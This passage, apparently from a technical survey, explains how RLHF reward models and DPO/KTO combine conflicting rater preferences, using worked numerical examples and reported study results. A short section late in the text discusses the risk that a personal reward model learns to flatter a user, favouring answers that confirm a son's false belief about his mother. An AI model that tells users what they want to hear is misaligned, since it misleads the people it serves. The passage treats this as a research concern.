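Adding an answer that no rater ranks first can also change a Borda score. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, so the fitted score favors A by 0.41. Someone then adds B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. The 60 raters rank the answers A, B, B′, and the other 40 rank them B, B′, A, so B now has a higher Borda score than A.

| Pair | Actual share for the first answer | Share predicted after fitting |
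|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against B′ | 60% | 78% |
| B against B′ | 100% | 82% |

The Borda scores are 0.70 for B, 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B′. With A's fitted score set to 0, B's is about +0.31 and B′'s about −1.24. B now ranks above A, although no rater changed her mind about either. A still beats each of the others 60–40, but B beats its paraphrase 100–0, which raises B's Borda score above A's. The fitted model therefore wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A. A would still come second even if the 60 raters cared far more than the 40, which would give A the highest average value as well as the majority.

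Pools of model-written answers contain many near-copies because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas, each of which can be worded in many ways. The number of wordings in the pool depends largely on chance and on the developer's sampling settings. Whoever supplies the answers can also cheat by adding worse versions of an answer to raise its score, without influencing any rater.

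Procaccia and colleagues propose to fix this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space of possible answers, using an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. They then multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both answers.

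In their illustration, the space is a square of area 1, and the answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of one of the answers weighted 0.375, placed close to its corner. The copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025, but the two together have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone. The other two weights barely change.

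The method works when raters are split evenly between an answer and its copy. In one example, 35 raters rank three answers A, B, C, another 25 rank them A, C, B, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A's average win rate against the other answers is 0.60, and B's is 0.575. If someone adds a second version of C that ties with the first, B moves ahead, 0.63 to 0.60, because B beats C more often than A does. If A and B each get a weight of one-third and each version of C gets one-sixth, A leads again, and the weighted scores are the same as they would be without the second version.

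But even with reweighting, adding B′ puts B ahead of A. With weights of ½ for A and ¼ each for B and B′, and each answer counted as tying with itself, B's weighted score is 0.575 and A's is 0.55. Procaccia and colleagues' guarantee assumes that raters give similar answers similar values and choose nearly at random between them. Here every rater prefers B to B′, so the guarantee doesn't apply. This could easily happen in practice, because a paraphrase with an obvious typo is almost the same answer but could still lose every vote against the original.

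The guarantee also depends on the embedding. "Take this medicine with food" and "do not take this medicine with food" share most of their words. If the embedding puts them close together, they would count as repetitions even though they give opposite advice. Halpern and colleagues say that the developer no longer has to find the duplicates but has to decide which answers count as close.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under standard fitting, descriptions of romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions of art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies. With reweighting, the scores stayed about the same. The researchers built the pool to show the effect, and they say the test doesn't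 measure how often near-copies cause trouble in real data.

### Reducing the votes to majority labels

Many developers collect several votes on a pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. The new rule is Copeland's, which ranks an answer by how many others it beats by majority vote, however narrowly. In the example with the clumsy paraphrase, A beats two answers, B beats one and B′ beats none, so A comes first again.

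A drawback of majority labels is that a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split get the same label. Near-copies of an answer can also still affect which answer wins the most comparisons when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so each answer has one win. If we add a copy of B that ties with B, A has two wins and every other answer has one.

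No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Each two-thirds majority requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, in favor of the winner, but the gaps around any loop of three scores must add up to zero. A reward model fitted to the original vote shares gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how a reward model's excess loss changes when it uses a more detailed description of each answer. They split this loss into the part that comes from treating different answers as the same and the part that comes from votes no single score can fit. More detail shrinks the first part because the model can tell more answers apart. It also gives the model more cycles to fit, and under mild conditions the paper's lower bound on the second part rises. In tests on jokes,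 sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

A model that can assign scores freely can ignore extra detail, so adding detail can't raise its lowest possible loss. In Dong and colleagues' three-answer cycle, for example, equal scores fit best and the total loss is the same whether or not the description separates all three answers. Limited data or imperfect training, rather than the detail itself, probably explains why a medium level of detail works best.

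Majority labels also require several raters per pair, which InstructGPT mostly didn't have. Fitting to many single votes leads back towards the Borda count.

### When the fit reverses a unanimous preference

If fitting can adjust each answer's score independently, A scores higher than B whenever every rater prefers A to B. This is because any rater who prefers B to some other answer also prefers A to that answer, so A has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so fitting can't adjust each one independently.

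*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward model, which scores each answer by taking a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. A developer gets such a model by freezing a language model and training only a new last layer.

Suppose that, of three answers, the more helpful ones are less safe. Sixty raters judge by helpfulness alone and forty by safety alone, so the more helpful answer wins every pair 60–40.

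| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 0.54 |

The best-fitting scores rise in equal steps. Going from X to Y adds one point of helpfulness and loses two of safety, while going from Y to Z adds two and loses one. The only weights that produce these steps are +0.09 for each point of helpfulness and −0.09 for each point of safety, so the fitted model penalizes safety even though no rater dislikes it. All 100 raters would prefer a new answer with 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety to Y, because it is better on both counts, but the model scores it 0.09 lower than Y.

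Collecting votes on the new pair would usually correct this. If the raters also compare Y with an improved version of it, and every pair counts equally, the fitted model reverses their unanimous preference only when the improvement is tiny, at most about 0.02 points of helpfulness and 0.04 of safety. Ge and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for Bradley–Terry and a wide family of similar loss functions, even when the developer has every rater's full ranking and a separate linear model could fit each rater perfectly.

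*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the reversals to a limit on how much the model can separate its scores. Raters who disagree pull the scores in opposite directions, so the model is penalized for large gaps. Types of comparison that are common, or that involve large differences between answers, have the most influence on where the model puts its limited separation. A small difference of an unusual kind has little influence, even if every rater agrees about it.

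More flexible models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, provided the parameters have a suitable limit. The proof for networks uses a carefully arranged pool of answers that grows quickly with the width. For a layer of 1,000 units, the pool would contain about 1.5 billion answers, and the raters would have to compare every pair. A smaller pool might also work, but the proof is weak evidence that a large reward model will often contradict unanimous raters in practice.

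Majority labels don't prevent the reversals. Every linear method that uses only these labels must sometimes overrule unanimous raters, because the labels don't distinguish 100% agreement from 51%. Ge and colleagues show a weaker guarantee, which is that if a linear model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, fitting to majority labels will find it.

Their alternative builds a ranking from the top down. At each position, it considers only answers that a linear model could put there and picks the one with the most majority wins. It never places an answer above one that all raters prefer to it. This satisfies both requirements, though Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that broke the two requirements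 less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting, on synthetic and real preferences. This algorithm is also limited to linear models and needs a faster version for large pools.

Hollender and Kraiczy prefer changing the data to changing the method. They show that, for linear models and under suitable assumptions, ordinary fitting respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each pair are always the same distance apart. Real comparisons don't meet these conditions, but a developer could get closer to them by collecting more comparisons of rare kinds or giving them more weight. The fitted model can still go against the majority on pairs where the raters disagree.

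### The case for pooling

Pooling works best when raters disagree by mistake. If each rater picks the better answer 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 raters is wrong only about 2% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if hidden context adds random variation to each answer's value, independently and from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average values. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because raters differ by ten points about N and by only one about P. Shared mistakes break it too. If all the raters are impressed by confident language, adding more raters won't help.

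A pooled model also needs very few comparisons from each rater. If one rater prefers a short answer about recipes and another prefers a short answer about train times, the model can use both preferences to score a new answer about hotels. A separate model for each rater would have to learn from that rater's comparisons alone, and many raters supply only a few.

When raters hold different values, the Borda count tends to favor answers that most of them can accept. Suppose there are three answers to the question about moving an ageing parent into a care home. One starts from the carer's limits, one starts from family duty, and a balanced answer gives both equal space. Of 100 raters, 40 rank the limits answer first, the balanced answer second and the duty answer last. Another 35 rank duty first, balanced second and limits last, and the other 25 rank balanced first, duty second and limits last.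 The balanced answer has the fewest first places but the highest Borda score, 0.625, against 0.475 for duty and 0.40 for limits. A rule that counted only first choices would pick the limits answer, which 60 of the raters put last. Halpern and colleagues note the standard criticism that this tendency rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Comparisons also limit each rater's influence. A rater can't give her vote more weight by saying she feels strongly, although she may still gain by misreporting which answer she prefers.

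Pooling goes wrong less easily when raters mostly agree. If every pair of responses split InstructGPT's raters in the same proportion, their 73% rate of agreement would correspond to a split of about 84–16. The smaller group's favorite would then have the higher average value only if its members cared more than five times as much as the others. Adding one clumsy paraphrase of that favorite can overturn a majority only if the majority is smaller than two-thirds, so it wouldn't overturn this one. Adding five would, if every rater considered each of them worse than the original.

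## Reward models that keep disagreement visible

When raters split more evenly than InstructGPT's did, a developer can train a reward model that records the split instead of merging it into one score. The proposed designs differ mainly in how much the developer has to know about the raters. They range from designs that use the same anonymous comparisons as a pooled model to designs that need a record of each person's choices.

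### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, works with ordinary anonymous comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a range of scores, which is supposed to cover the different values that raters place on it. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ (its standard deviation). The predicted chance of a choice is the chance that a random draw from one answer's curve beats a random draw from the other's:

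P(a rater prefers A to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The developer fits the model to the raters' choices the same way as with Bradley–Terry. A more flexible version replaces the bell curve with a list of evenly spaced scores, each with its own probability, so it can represent an answer that raters either love or hate.

The model learns the spread, σ, from an answer's wins and losses. Most answers usually beat weak rivals and lose to strong ones. An answer that half the raters love and half hate wins about half its comparisons, whether the rival is weak or strong. A single score can't reproduce that pattern, but a large σ can, because it pulls the answer's predicted chance of winning towards 50% against every rival.

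Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on the Anthropic dataset that mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's range. For the bell-curve model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on both together. A developer who didn't know that the data mixed two questions could have noticed from the low r² that something was missing. But r² also depends on the model's design, since the version with a list of scores gave 0.53 on the harmlessness half alone.

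The researchers then ranked answers cautiously, using the 1st percentile of each answer's range of scores. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. An answer that helps with a harmful request looks good by one standard and bad by the other, so its range should be wide and its 1st percentile low. The researchers repeated their test on prompts written to trick chatbots.

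| Reward model trained on both halves | Harmful reply scored higher | More helpful answer identified, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When they ranked replies by average score, both new models preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did, so the whole benefit came from the cautious ranking. That ranking lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points in one version and didn't lower it in the other. The lowest rate of preferring the harmful reply was still well above the 3.7% of the model trained on harmlessness comparisons alone. A developer who can record which question each rater was answering should do so, then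 train a separate model for each of the two questions and combine them deliberately.

Cautious ranking suits questions of harm, where a serious objection from a few raters may be reason enough to avoid an answer. But it doesn't help minority views. Raters disagree about both the care-home answer that starts from family duty and the one that starts from the carer's limits, so both could rank below a bland answer that nobody minds.

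A range of scores also can't show how strongly raters feel if their votes don't record it. To predict the 60–40 vote in the Pell Grant example, the model must give a higher average score to the answer that leaves out the grants, no matter how widely it spreads each answer's scores.

### Two extra labels for each answer

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores in a bell-curve model. Doubling every average and every spread doesn't change the predicted choices or the ranking of answers, whether by average or by percentile. But policy training weighs scores against the KL penalty, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β.

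One proposal is to fix the scale with two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, for each answer: whether it clears a low bar, and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of raters think an answer clears the low bar while 50% think it clears the high one. The only bell curve that fits these figures has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% think the answer clears the low bar, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

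In the experiments, the team based the anchors on scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges, rather than on ratings from a panel of people. They set the bars at fixed percentiles of those scores. For models trained on MultiPref, adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On another test, PPE-P, the version with Skywork anchors scored 56.3%, lower than the 59.3% for plain Bradley–Terry. When trained on two other datasets, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, the anchored models beat plain Bradley–Terry on PPE-P by roughly half a point to two points.

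The anchored models learned from a strong outside scorer and the comparison models did not, so some of the gain may come from copying that scorer. A single score per answer also doesn't show whether people disagree. The anchors would tie the spread to raters' disagreement only if several raters supplied them.

Fang and colleagues also trained a small policy against each reward model and had a larger reward model judge the results. The policies trained on majority labels or on the bell-curve model without anchors soon deteriorated, while those trained with anchors stayed stable. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, ranking by a lower percentile gave better picks.

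### Reward models that split like the raters

If several people have voted on each pair of answers, the developer can try to reproduce the split directly. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train an ensemble of reward models and assign each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the models that score an answer higher have a combined weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. In the care-home question, 60% of raters prefer the answer that starts from the carer's limits, so the models that score that answer higher should have a combined weight of 0.6.

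The team builds the ensemble one model at a time. They fit the first reward model to the vote shares, then subtract the ensemble's share from the raters' share on each pair. They fit the next model to these differences, which focuses it on the pairs the ensemble gets most wrong, and then recompute all the weights. They don't need to know who cast which vote, or to sort raters into groups.

The experiments used ensembles of up to eight models, all starting from Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. Three of the datasets had human raters, with an average of 3.5 to 7.6 votes per pair. Two to four models were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward model could, and going beyond about six brought little improvement.

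This comparison treats a single reward model as predicting 100% for one answer, so its squared error is at least 0.09 on a pair where raters split 70–30. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 70% would have no error on that pair, but a policy trained on its scores would still move towards the same answer for everybody, which the ensemble is meant to prevent.

The number of models doesn't have to grow with the population. If a developer drew 25 raters at random and had a perfect reward model of each, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, whether the population was a thousand or a billion. Halpern and colleagues also prove that models that represent extreme views can carry only limited weight in a well-calibrated ensemble, and that a developer can remove them. This guarantee is loose, because under one setting of their formula a typical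 error of 10 points could grow to as much as 35 after the removal.

An ensemble can match how raters split on every pair of answers without any of its models matching a real rater's combination of views. Suppose that raters split evenly on the care-home question and on whether a eulogy should contain jokes, and that every rater who favors family duty dislikes jokes in eulogies. An ensemble could have one model that favors family duty and jokes, and another that favors the carer's limits and no jokes. The ensemble would reproduce both splits, but neither model would represent any rater.

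Pairwise comparisons among three answers can also hide differences in how raters rank them. Suppose half the raters rank the care-home answers in the order limits, balanced, duty, and the other half rank them duty, balanced, limits. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But nobody in the first population puts the balanced answer first, while a third of the raters in the second do.

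To check whether the models in an ensemble had different preferences, the team had each one rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. For MultiPref, the correlations between their rankings ran from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The models differ, but one fitted to leftover data might differ from the rest because it has learned noise. Each reward model needs its own round of fine-tuning and then its own policy, but the team trained only the reward models.

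### What a second comparison reveals

The developer could settle the eulogy example by checking which choices came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no M-estimator can reliably estimate how much they differ in the strength of their preference between two answers. M-estimators are methods that fit a model by minimizing an average loss, as Bradley–Terry fitting does. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two accounts of the raters predict the same vote shares on every question, no finite set of anonymous comparisons can distinguish them. Distributional preference learning gets its spreads by assuming that each answer's score varies independently of the others.

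Suppose 1,000 people each compare the family-duty answer with the carer's-limits answer once, and the votes split evenly. Everyone may have been indifferent and picked at random, or two groups of 500 may have strong and opposite preferences. Asking the same people either the same question again or a similar one would show which.

Now suppose each person also makes a similar choice about a sick brother. If nobody cares, a person's two choices will match half the time. If people fall into two firm camps, each person's two choices will always match. Ten people are enough to tell these cases apart, because the chance that ten indifferent people would all make matching pairs of choices is 1 in 1,024. The developer needs only a random ID that links each person's answers, not their names.

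In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe two mathematical studies that make this precise. Both assume that each rater scores answers by a weighted sum of known features. One comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish general indifference from an even split between opposing camps, but two are enough, under mild further conditions, to work out how common each type of rater is. They also note that asking raters to pick the best of three answers can reveal nearly everything about the population in a similar model, and that the time a rater takes to choose can indicate how strongly she feels.

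These results are about the population as a whole. With two comparisons from each of enough people, a developer can learn that 40% put family duty first across a range of questions, but can't reliably tell which people are in that 40%. A developer who wants to serve individuals needs to know more about each person.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who can sort raters into groups can fit a reward model to each group and then decide how much weight each group gets. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both answers average 2, but a developer might reasonably prefer the first.

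MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds in that preference. It trains the policy to make the average reward of the worst-off group as high as possible:

maximize over π: the smallest, over groups g, of E[ r_g(x, y) ]

If the chatbot for college applicants mentions Pell Grants a fraction q of the time, the better-off students get an average of 10 − q and the poorer ones get 10q. Without the KL penalty, the lower of these averages is highest at q = 10/11, so the chatbot would mention the grants 91% of the time, whereas the pooled model's policy almost never mentioned them.

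The size of a group makes no difference. Suppose 1% of students hate hearing about the grants, and assign a value of −1 to an answer that mentions them and 10 to one that doesn't. If the chatbot mentions the grants with probability q, this group gets an average value of 10 − 11q, so the chatbot would now mention them only 48% of the time. Raters also have an incentive to make themselves look worse off than they are.

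Comparisons can't show which group is worst off, because they determine only the differences between scores within each group's reward model. If we add ten points to every score from the poorer students' model, it fits their comparisons equally well, but those students no longer count as the worst off and the chatbot never mentions the grants. The developer has to make a judgment about fairness by choosing a common zero, perhaps the average score of the starting policy's answers.

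Sorting raters into groups is difficult because people who share a demographic label often disagree, as Ali and colleagues found, and a small group may supply too few comparisons to train on. A developer can instead group raters by their choices. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, did this with 21 raters of text summaries. They learned a list of numbers for each rater along with a reward model, put raters with similar lists together to form two groups, and trained a separate reward model for each group.

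The two group models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, and the pooled model did so 52.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so none of the three had learned much about the raters. The groups themselves may not be real. Each rater had a list of eight numbers, and the two most similar lists had a similarity of 0.80. If the lists were random, about one of the 210 pairs would be that similar.

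### A reward model for each person

A personal reward model scores an answer for a particular user. Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced by Poddar and colleagues in 2024, compresses a fixed number of one person's comparisons into a short code and feeds the code to the reward model along with the answer. Training requires the developer to know which comparisons came from the same person. It can also fail through posterior collapse, in which the reward model learns to ignore the code and ends up as a pooled model.

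*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents P3L, a method for robots and other simulated agents that works without rater identities in the crowd data. P3L turns each recorded movement into a list of numbers and, for each comparison, subtracts the rejected movement's list from the chosen one's. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. It treats each direction and its opposite as two possible tastes, such as going for the microwave and avoiding it.

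A new user then compares some pairs of movements herself. P3L gives more weight to the tastes that predict her choices well, and adds them up into a reward for her. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward. P3L uses the anonymous crowd only to list the ways in which people differ. It doesn't have to work out which tastes go together in the crowd, because the user's answers show her own tastes.

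Kalra and colleagues tested P3L in several simulated settings. In one, a robot arm in a kitchen could open the microwave, move the kettle or flip a light switch, and each simulated user wanted it to do one of the three.

| Reward model | Rater identities in the crowd data | User's choices predicted | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Not used | 53% | 18% |
| VPL | Used | 51% | 13% |
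| P3L | Not used | 83% | 24% |
| P3L | Used | 84% | 80% |

The two versions of P3L predicted users' choices about equally well, but the version with identities completed more than three times as many tasks. With four possible tasks, the anonymous version's success rate fell to 5%, compared with 66% for the version with identities. Predicting which of two recorded movements a user prefers was evidently not enough to train a robot to do what the user wanted.

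The anonymous version did better in a simpler setting where an arm reaches for targets. After 30 comparisons from a user whose target was missing from the training data, it predicted 94% of her choices, while VPL predicted 42%. On a simulated humanoid, P3L also trained faster, taking 7 to 14 seconds compared with five hours for VPL. But each new user needs her own round of reinforcement learning, which would take a lot of compute with a large language model. Each simulated user also had a single goal, whereas someone asking about a care home may care about duty, money and sleep at once.

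### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling preferences trains a model for an average user who doesn't exist. A person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style of communication at once. If 60% of people share the majority taste on each of three unrelated matters, only 22% share it on all three.

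She also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but draws from it the weaker point that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgment. She thinks personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. As evidence, she reports that personalized models beat others by 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks.

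Gârbacea agrees that some questions need the same answer for everyone. She would let developers freely personalize style, tone, length and technical level, but would require safeguards such as transparency and user control when they personalize answers on value-laden or sensitive topics. Answers involving facts, safety-critical information or harm to other people would not vary by user.

Gârbacea's case is strongest for style, where a wrong guess does little damage. Her safeguards limit what a developer may do, but they don't settle what the model should say on a value-laden question like the care-home one. Someone also has to decide which topics count as sensitive, and people disagree about that too. She suggests open deliberation whose results people can contest, which is another way of combining many people's preferences.

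Most users also give a developer very little to learn from. Gârbacea replies that one graphics processor can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a shared model, and that some methods adapt to a user from a few examples. The first reply addresses the difficulty of running personal models, not of learning what each person wants. If a user prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time, there is a 15% chance that they pick it five times or fewer in ten comparisons, in which case the developer would see no sign of the preference. The developer also has many preferences to learn besides length. Gârbacea mentions a sensible compromise, which is a reward with a shared part and a personal part, so that the model falls back on what most people like when it knows little about the user.

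Collecting more data makes privacy worse. Gârbacea warns that seemingly harmless preferences about style and content can reveal someone's politics, health or finances. She recommends collecting as little as possible, letting people inspect and delete their profiles, and using techniques such as differential privacy, which adds noise so that no individual's data has much effect on the result. Differential privacy works for data from a crowd, but a personal reward model is useful only if one individual's data has a large effect. P3L's approach would help if it could be made to work for language, because the crowd could stay anonymous and the user's comparisons could stay on her device.

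The most serious objection is that a personal reward model may learn to favor answers that tell people what they want to hear. Suppose a man believes that his mother is faking her memory loss, and he prefers answers that agree with him. In a pooled model, ratings from people who don't share his suspicion outweigh his. A reward model fitted mainly to his choices has few other ratings to offset them.

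Gârbacea's rule that facts must be the same for everyone helps only partly. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still dwell on the few signs that support his suspicion, and she allows developers to personalize emphasis. She proposes satisfying users' preferences while requiring that they see diverse viewpoints, and points out that many people would rather not live in a filter bubble. She reports no experiment that tests these proposals. She also argues that pooling itself affects what people think, citing a study in which prolonged use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%.

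### Choosing a view when the model answers

Even if a developer has recorded every view accurately, the model still has to answer a user who asks about her mother and the care home. In their paper on calibrated ensembles, Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The system can collect an answer from every policy and either show them all or merge them into one. It can pick the policy that best matches a preference the user has declared. Or it can pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

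Showing several answers keeps the minority's view visible but makes replies long, and merging them into one answer again raises the problem of how much space each view should get. Choosing one answer at random keeps the proportions right across all users. This is a reasonable way to vary short stories, but a woman who asks about her mother twice could get the carer's-limits answer the first time and the family-duty answer the second. On the most contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues would often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal, though they warn that an apparently neutral answer can hide a slant.

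Letting the user declare a preference respects her wishes best, but she may be asking because she hasn't made up her mind. Many users will never declare anything, so the developer also needs a default. This could be the answer preferred by the view with the most weight, the answer with the highest average score, or the answer that is least bad for the worst-off group. In the Pell Grant example, the first rule favors leaving out the grants, and the other two favor mentioning them.

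## Training on comparisons without a reward model

Ensembles and personal models make the reward model more elaborate, while direct alignment removes it and trains the policy on the raters' stored judgments. The training loss still has to combine judgments that conflict, so removing the reward model does not necessarily give raters back their direct influence.

### DPO

With a reward model, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, run this formula backwards. If a set of scores determines the best policy, then any policy also determines the scores for which it would be the best:

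r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. That leaves the first term, the implied score, which is positive for answers that have become more likely since training began and negative for those that have become less likely. Putting implied scores into the reward model's loss gives DPO's loss:

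loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting policy, computes the probability of each answer under both the frozen copy and the policy being trained, and then adjusts the policy being trained. That policy doesn't have to generate any answers during training.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. Both implied scores start at 0, so the loss is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.03 and 0.02, the implied scores become +0.04 and −0.07, and the loss falls only to 0.64. For the policy to imply a 73% chance that a rater prefers the chosen answer, the gap between the scores must reach one point. This requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's to grow from its starting value by a factor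 of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

In DPO, each comparison makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger update when the implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. When raters split 60–40, the opposing updates cancel out once the implied scores differ by 0.41, which predicts the same 60–40 split. A fitted reward model settles at the same gap. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO with a reward model.

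### KTO

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs-down has seen only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduces a loss function for single answers labeled good or bad. It is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this account, people measure an outcome from a reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. The ratio was about 2.25 for the median person in one study.

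KTO's implied score is s = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), which is DPO's without the β. Its reference point z is the average of s over the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out the loss in full. With simpler symbols, it is

thumbs up: loss = w₊ · ( 1 − σ( c·(s − z) ) )

thumbs down: loss = w₋ · ( 1 − σ( c·(z − s) ) )

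Training pushes the implied score of a good answer above the reference point and that of a bad answer below it. The constant c controls how soon the push fades, and the developer chooses the weights w₊ and w₋.

KTO treats a divided vote differently from DPO. Suppose a share q of raters give an answer a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, the net push on the answer is proportional to 2q − 1. An answer that 51% of raters like therefore moves in the same direction as one that 99% like, only more slowly, and the two sides don't balance at any gap. If a thumbs-down counts double, the approval an answer needs to gain probability rises from more than half of raters to more than two-thirds. This protects a minority that objects to a popular answer, but not one that likes an unpopular answer.

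Rating answers one at a time can also reverse the result of comparing them. In the Pell Grant example, 60% of raters value the answer that omits the grants at 10 and the answer that mentions them at 9, while the other 40% value the two answers at 0 and 10 respectively. The answer that omits the grants therefore wins a head-to-head vote. But if raters give a thumbs-up to any answer worth at least 5, it gets 60% approval and the answer that mentions the grants gets 100%. If raters approve only of answers worth 10, the answer that omits the grants wins again, 60% to 40%. The developer rarely knows which threshold users apply.

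Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. They split existing comparisons into separate labels, marking each chosen answer good and each rejected one bad. KTO could still match DPO after they removed up to 90% of the good examples. An even cruder method, a version of PPO that gave +1 to chosen answers and −1 to rejected ones, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. These results suggest that training doesn't need paired answers or finely graded scores. They are weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, which come only from those who choose to respond. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue for such ratings because companies can collect them faster and more cheaply than comparisons.

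### The same election without the reward model

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that DPO also ranks answers by Borda score. With unlimited data, the answers with the highest Borda scores gain the most probability relative to the starting policy. The proof is the same as for reward models, except that it uses the scores DPO implies instead of fitted scores. A clumsy paraphrase that moves an answer to the top of a reward model's ranking can therefore do the same under DPO.

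The result also depends on which answers the developer sampled. In one of the paper's examples, half the raters are type 1 and half are type 2, and they choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

| Answer | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

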